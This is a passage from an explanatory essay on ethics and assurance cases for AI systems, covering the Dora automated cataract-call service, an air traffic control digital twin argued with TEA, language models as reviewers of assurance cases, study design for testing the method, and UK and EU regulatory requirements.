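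Kaas and colleagues link this danger to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, because the clinician would take the blame instead of the hospital and Ufonia. It is also unclear how far she is legally liable if she follows a mistaken recommendation or overrides a correct one.

Better accuracy would reduce the number of such cases without changing who takes the blame for them, so a team that studied only safety and cost could miss the problem. The developer's analysis of possible failures covered mainly dangers to patients and their data, and the authors admit that the existing work had considered risks to clinicians less thoroughly than risks to anyone else.

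The group suggested that hospitals state clearly who is responsible for what, support clinicians when something goes wrong, and give them opportunities to develop their skills so that they share in the gains. Hospitals and Ufonia could also press for clearer legislation. For patients, the group proposed that they be offered a choice of a human caller and a number to ring with concerns, and that hospitals or Ufonia reinvest some of their gains in staff and infrastructure.

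A written statement of responsibilities could leave the clinician worse off if it merely confirmed that she was answerable for every call. To protect her, the hospital would have to accept responsibility for its decision to use Dora. It could, for instance, promise to pay any compensation itself, but her professional regulator could still investigate her.

### What happened to Dora afterwards

The 2023 results were interim, and the researchers planned further workshops with a wider group. No final report seems to have followed, and the University of York presents the 2023 paper as its evaluation of PRAISE in practice. There is no published account of whether the workshops led any hospital to clarify its clinicians' responsibilities or offer patients a human caller.

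Meanwhile, the Dora service grew. SBRI Healthcare, an NHS-funded innovation programme, reports a total of over 75,000 consultations in 16 trusts and regions. PRAISE has had a more visible effect on research than on Dora. York's later BIG argument builds on it, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation, which helped to fund the Dora study.

One development does address a concern raised in the workshops, that patients whose first language is not English might receive worse care. In July 2025, the University of York's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations* (2025) announced a trial of Dora in ten other languages, with 800 cataract patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Every patient will still attend the usual appointment in person, so a clinician has a chance to catch anything Dora misses. York's researchers will help develop a safety framework for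 the trial. However, nothing published shows that the ethics case prompted the project, and the commercial and medical reasons for adding languages are strong enough to explain it.

*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-hour discussion that researchers held with seven Turkish-speaking adults to prepare for the trial. The participants heard a recorded call before the moderator told them that an AI was speaking. They were willing to accept such calls for routine checks, on conditions. They worried about fraud and wanted proof that a call was genuine, such as the caller giving their hospital number. They also wanted slower speech and a chance to ask questions.

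Kaas and colleagues do not mention fear of a fraudulent caller among the risks to patients. The discussion also revealed a possible gain in autonomy. Several participants depended on their grown-up children to translate, and some did not want relatives or interpreters to hear about their health. A machine that spoke Turkish might let them talk about it in private. Seven people recruited through one charity cannot represent all Turkish-speaking patients, and Sevgi and colleagues recognise that more isolated people may have other priorities. But this small group still raised points that the developers and academics had not reported three years earlier.

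The trial will also use a different version of Dora. According to Sevgi and colleagues, the English version follows fixed rules to ask about redness, pain, vision, flashing lights and floaters, and a fixed procedure then gives a pass or fail. Kaas and colleagues had described a conversation model that learned from complete conversations, so either the product or its description has changed. In the trial, a large language model will hold the conversation, while a fixed procedure still makes the recommendation. Evidence that the older version does not mislead patients would not show the same for a language model that answers questions in its own words.

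### Cases from healthcare and air traffic control

TEA has produced more examples than PRAISE, but they are further from a finished ethical argument. The 2024 report by Burr and colleagues includes two cases about fairness and health equity, one for the heart-imaging software described earlier and one for a tool that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The report presents both as illustrations of how a team could argue for fairness at each stage of a project, and they show that people can express such an argument on the platform. To show that the diabetes tool was fair, its developers would need results for actual groups of patients, and someone outside the project would need to check those results.

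A more detailed example comes from aviation. NATS, Britain's main provider of air traffic control, is working with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on a digital twin of the airspace over part of Britain. They use this simulation to train and test AI systems that direct aircraft. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used TEA to argue that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for this purpose.

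Their argument has four branches, covering the incoming flight data, the virtual airspace, the prediction of flight paths, and the connection to the AI systems. Each branch depends on the one before it. For example, if the data wrongly record an instruction to descend later as an instruction to descend now, the simulated aircraft will descend too soon, however good the prediction software is. Eleven main claims support the branches, and Keane and his co-authors worked out in detail the evidence for parts of two of them.

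The first concerns GPT-5, which the twin uses to invent traffic for training. The claim is that GPT-5 produces the scenario a user requests, such as one with a given number of aircraft and routes. The team varied the number of aircraft from two to 30, averaged the results over ten artificial sectors of airspace, and required a perfect score. GPT-5 met this standard when it could retry after software flagged its mistakes, and came close without that help. The team proposes that air traffic controllers score the results of requests that are harder to check automatically, such as one for two aircraft flying in line while a third crosses their path.

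The second concerns the descent of one type of aircraft, the Boeing 737-800. Because pilots and loads vary, the digital twin generates a range of possible descents, which the team compared with real flights. They measured the average shift needed to turn one distribution into the other. This was about 32 seconds for the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent, and 180 to 187 feet per minute for the rate of descent.

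The two claims differ in whether evidence could refute them. A single persistent mistake by GPT-5 would refute the first, but the team set no pass mark for the second. It relies for now on whether the distributions look similar and whether its model is improving, so nobody can yet say whether 32 seconds is good enough. Keane and colleagues state this as an assumption and give their reasons, including the lack of a suitable benchmark. The method was useful here because it lets readers see exactly where the argument is incomplete. An ordinary research paper with the same results might have given the impression that someone had judged them sufficient.

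Keane and colleagues describe their case as a map of the evidence they still need, and do not claim that the twin has passed. They planned to discuss it with regulators and other experts at a workshop in March 2026. They leave safety, security and the ethical sections of European aviation guidance for a larger argument, so their case is evidence about TEA as a way to organise technical work. It also suggests how hard an ethical version would be. The engineers can measure a descent to the second but have not settled how large an error to allow, and the developers of a therapy app would have to set a similar limit for something like loss of independence.

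### Language models as reviewers

In practice, these arguments can be very long and hard to review. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, explain that reviewers sometimes have to extract the argument from such a document before they can criticise it. Tired reviewers may then comment on the presentation and neglect the reasoning.

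Yu and Sivakumar's team tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. The researchers turned established review criteria into precise rules and used those rules to write instructions for the models. They then asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1.

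The models found and described some real faults. They also invented some, and some of their comments were too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better, but judging a review by how it reads would still be a problem, because a coherent and informative review can miss the one flaw that makes a system dangerous. A stronger test would plant known faults in a case and count how many the model found.

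A model reviewing an ethics case could flag a claim about consent that has no supporting evidence, or a hospital's use of two definitions of "fair". It could also suggest groups that may be missing from the case, perhaps including the frontline clinicians in the Dora case. But the document alone would not reveal that the hospital's clinicians feel unable to object to Dora. Automated review might even make matters worse if a company revised its wording until the model flagged nothing, without changing the system.

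### What would show that the method works

Kaas and colleagues say that PRAISE brought out issues the team might otherwise have overlooked or underplayed. The Dora study does not test this claim, because it includes no comparison with what the same people would have noticed without the template. Doctors and ethicists who met four times to discuss an automated caller might have thought of liability anyway, and a frontline clinician might have raised it early on.

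Later improvements in Dora would also be hard to credit to the ethics case, because other people have been working on the product. Newcastle University's *Designing Conversational AI for Automated Healthcare Consultations* reports that linguists have compared Dora's calls with those of human clinicians and found ways to improve its conversation.

A convincing study would follow many teams about to introduce an AI system in a hospital. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to write an ethics case. The others would discuss the system for the same number of hours and with the same mix of people, but without a template. Without this comparison group, researchers couldn't tell whether any benefit came from the structure of the argument or from the meetings.

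Before starting, every team would list the problems it already knew about. Reviewers who did not know which teams had used the template would then judge what new problems each team found and whether the team changed the system in response. After a year, the researchers would interview patients and staff, examine complaints, and find out who had taken the blame for errors. This follow-up matters because a team could find many problems on paper without making anyone better off.

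Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 30% of teams make an important change after ordinary discussion and 60% after writing an ethics case. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 42 teams in each group. If the ethics case raised the share only to 45%, they would need about 160 in each. Nobody appears to have published such a study, and one interim case study by the developers of the product and the method is much weaker evidence.

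A cheaper first step would be to finish the Dora study by asking each trust that uses Dora whether it has adopted any of the suggested changes, and asking clinicians whether they know who is responsible when Dora makes a mistake. If most trusts had changed nothing, that would support Munn's claim that ethical principles are toothless. If several had changed their procedures and attributed the changes to the workshops, proponents would have their first direct evidence of an effect.

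### What regulators ask for

A hospital can use Dora lawfully without an ethics case. In 2023, Dora was registered as a medical device in the lowest risk class, and in most hospitals its use was also subject to two NHS standards, one for manufacturers of health software and one for the organisations that use it. Under these standards, Ufonia and the hospital must each write a clinical safety case arguing that they have controlled the dangers to patients. The organisation itself appoints the clinician who oversees this work.

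These standards provide a structured argument about one kind of harm. The hospital does not have to show that clinicians consented to Dora or that they share in its benefits. Kaas and colleagues add that new AI regulation does not generally require proof that a system does any good, although the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technologies expects such evidence.

Aviation is similar. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority recommends assurance cases for safety requirements, as Keane and colleagues note. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning lists objectives and suggests ways to meet them, and it covers ethics and explainability as well as safety. Most of the objectives that Keane and colleagues used call for documents and test results, such as records of where data came from. A developer can meet many of these objectives one by one, but an assurance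 case must also explain why they are enough together.

Of these authorities, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closest to recommending an ethics case. Its *Annexe 5* is part of guidance on explaining AI decisions that the ICO wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, which partly explains why it resembles TEA. It advises organisations to start an argument when a project begins and continue it through design and use. The suggested top-level goals are fairness, responsibility, safety and performance, and beneficial and non-harmful impact. One example of a claim is that the quantity a model predicts does not reflect existing discrimination. Parents might dispute this claim if a model learns from social workers' past decisions.

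The ICO's advice is voluntary, and no official has to approve the result. The ICO suggests that organisations give the people affected a plain summary and keep sensitive evidence for auditors and other overseers. This could work if an independent auditor sees the evidence, but an organisation that never appoints one could publish the summary alone. The guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, so it may change.

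Once its rules on high-risk systems apply, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require some users to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement will cover public bodies and private providers of public services when they use certain systems, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Each must describe how it will use the system and how often, who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

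The organisation must then send its results to the national authority that supervises the market, but it does not have to wait for approval. Consulting the people affected is optional. The assessment covers rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, and it resembles the part of a PRAISE argument that deals with risks. An organisation could complete it without showing that the system brings any benefit or that benefits and risks are fairly distributed. The assessment applies only to listed uses of AI, such as deciding who receives public benefits, so it would probably not cover the robo-taxis.

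| Authority | What it asks for | Who reviews it | Which principles it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS clinical safety standards | A safety argument and the records behind it | A clinician appointed by the manufacturer or the hospital | Avoiding harm to patients |
| European aviation guidance | Documents and test results that meet listed objectives | Aviation authorities, when a system needs approval | Mainly safety, with sections on ethics and explainability |
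| ICO | A structured argument, as advice | Buyers or auditors, if the organisation involves them | Fairness, responsibility, safety and benefit |
| EU AI Act | A written assessment, compulsory for some users | A national authority receives it but need not approve it | Fundamental rights, including privacy and non-discrimination |

A hospital can set conditions when it buys a system, without waiting for the law to change. The ICO recommends assurance cases for this purpose because they let a buyer compare the seller's evidence with the buyer's own standards. An NHS trust could refuse to renew a contract for Dora until Ufonia supplied evidence about its effects on clinicians. The trust would also have to examine its own conduct, because Ufonia cannot decide how the trust treats a clinician after Dora makes a mistake.
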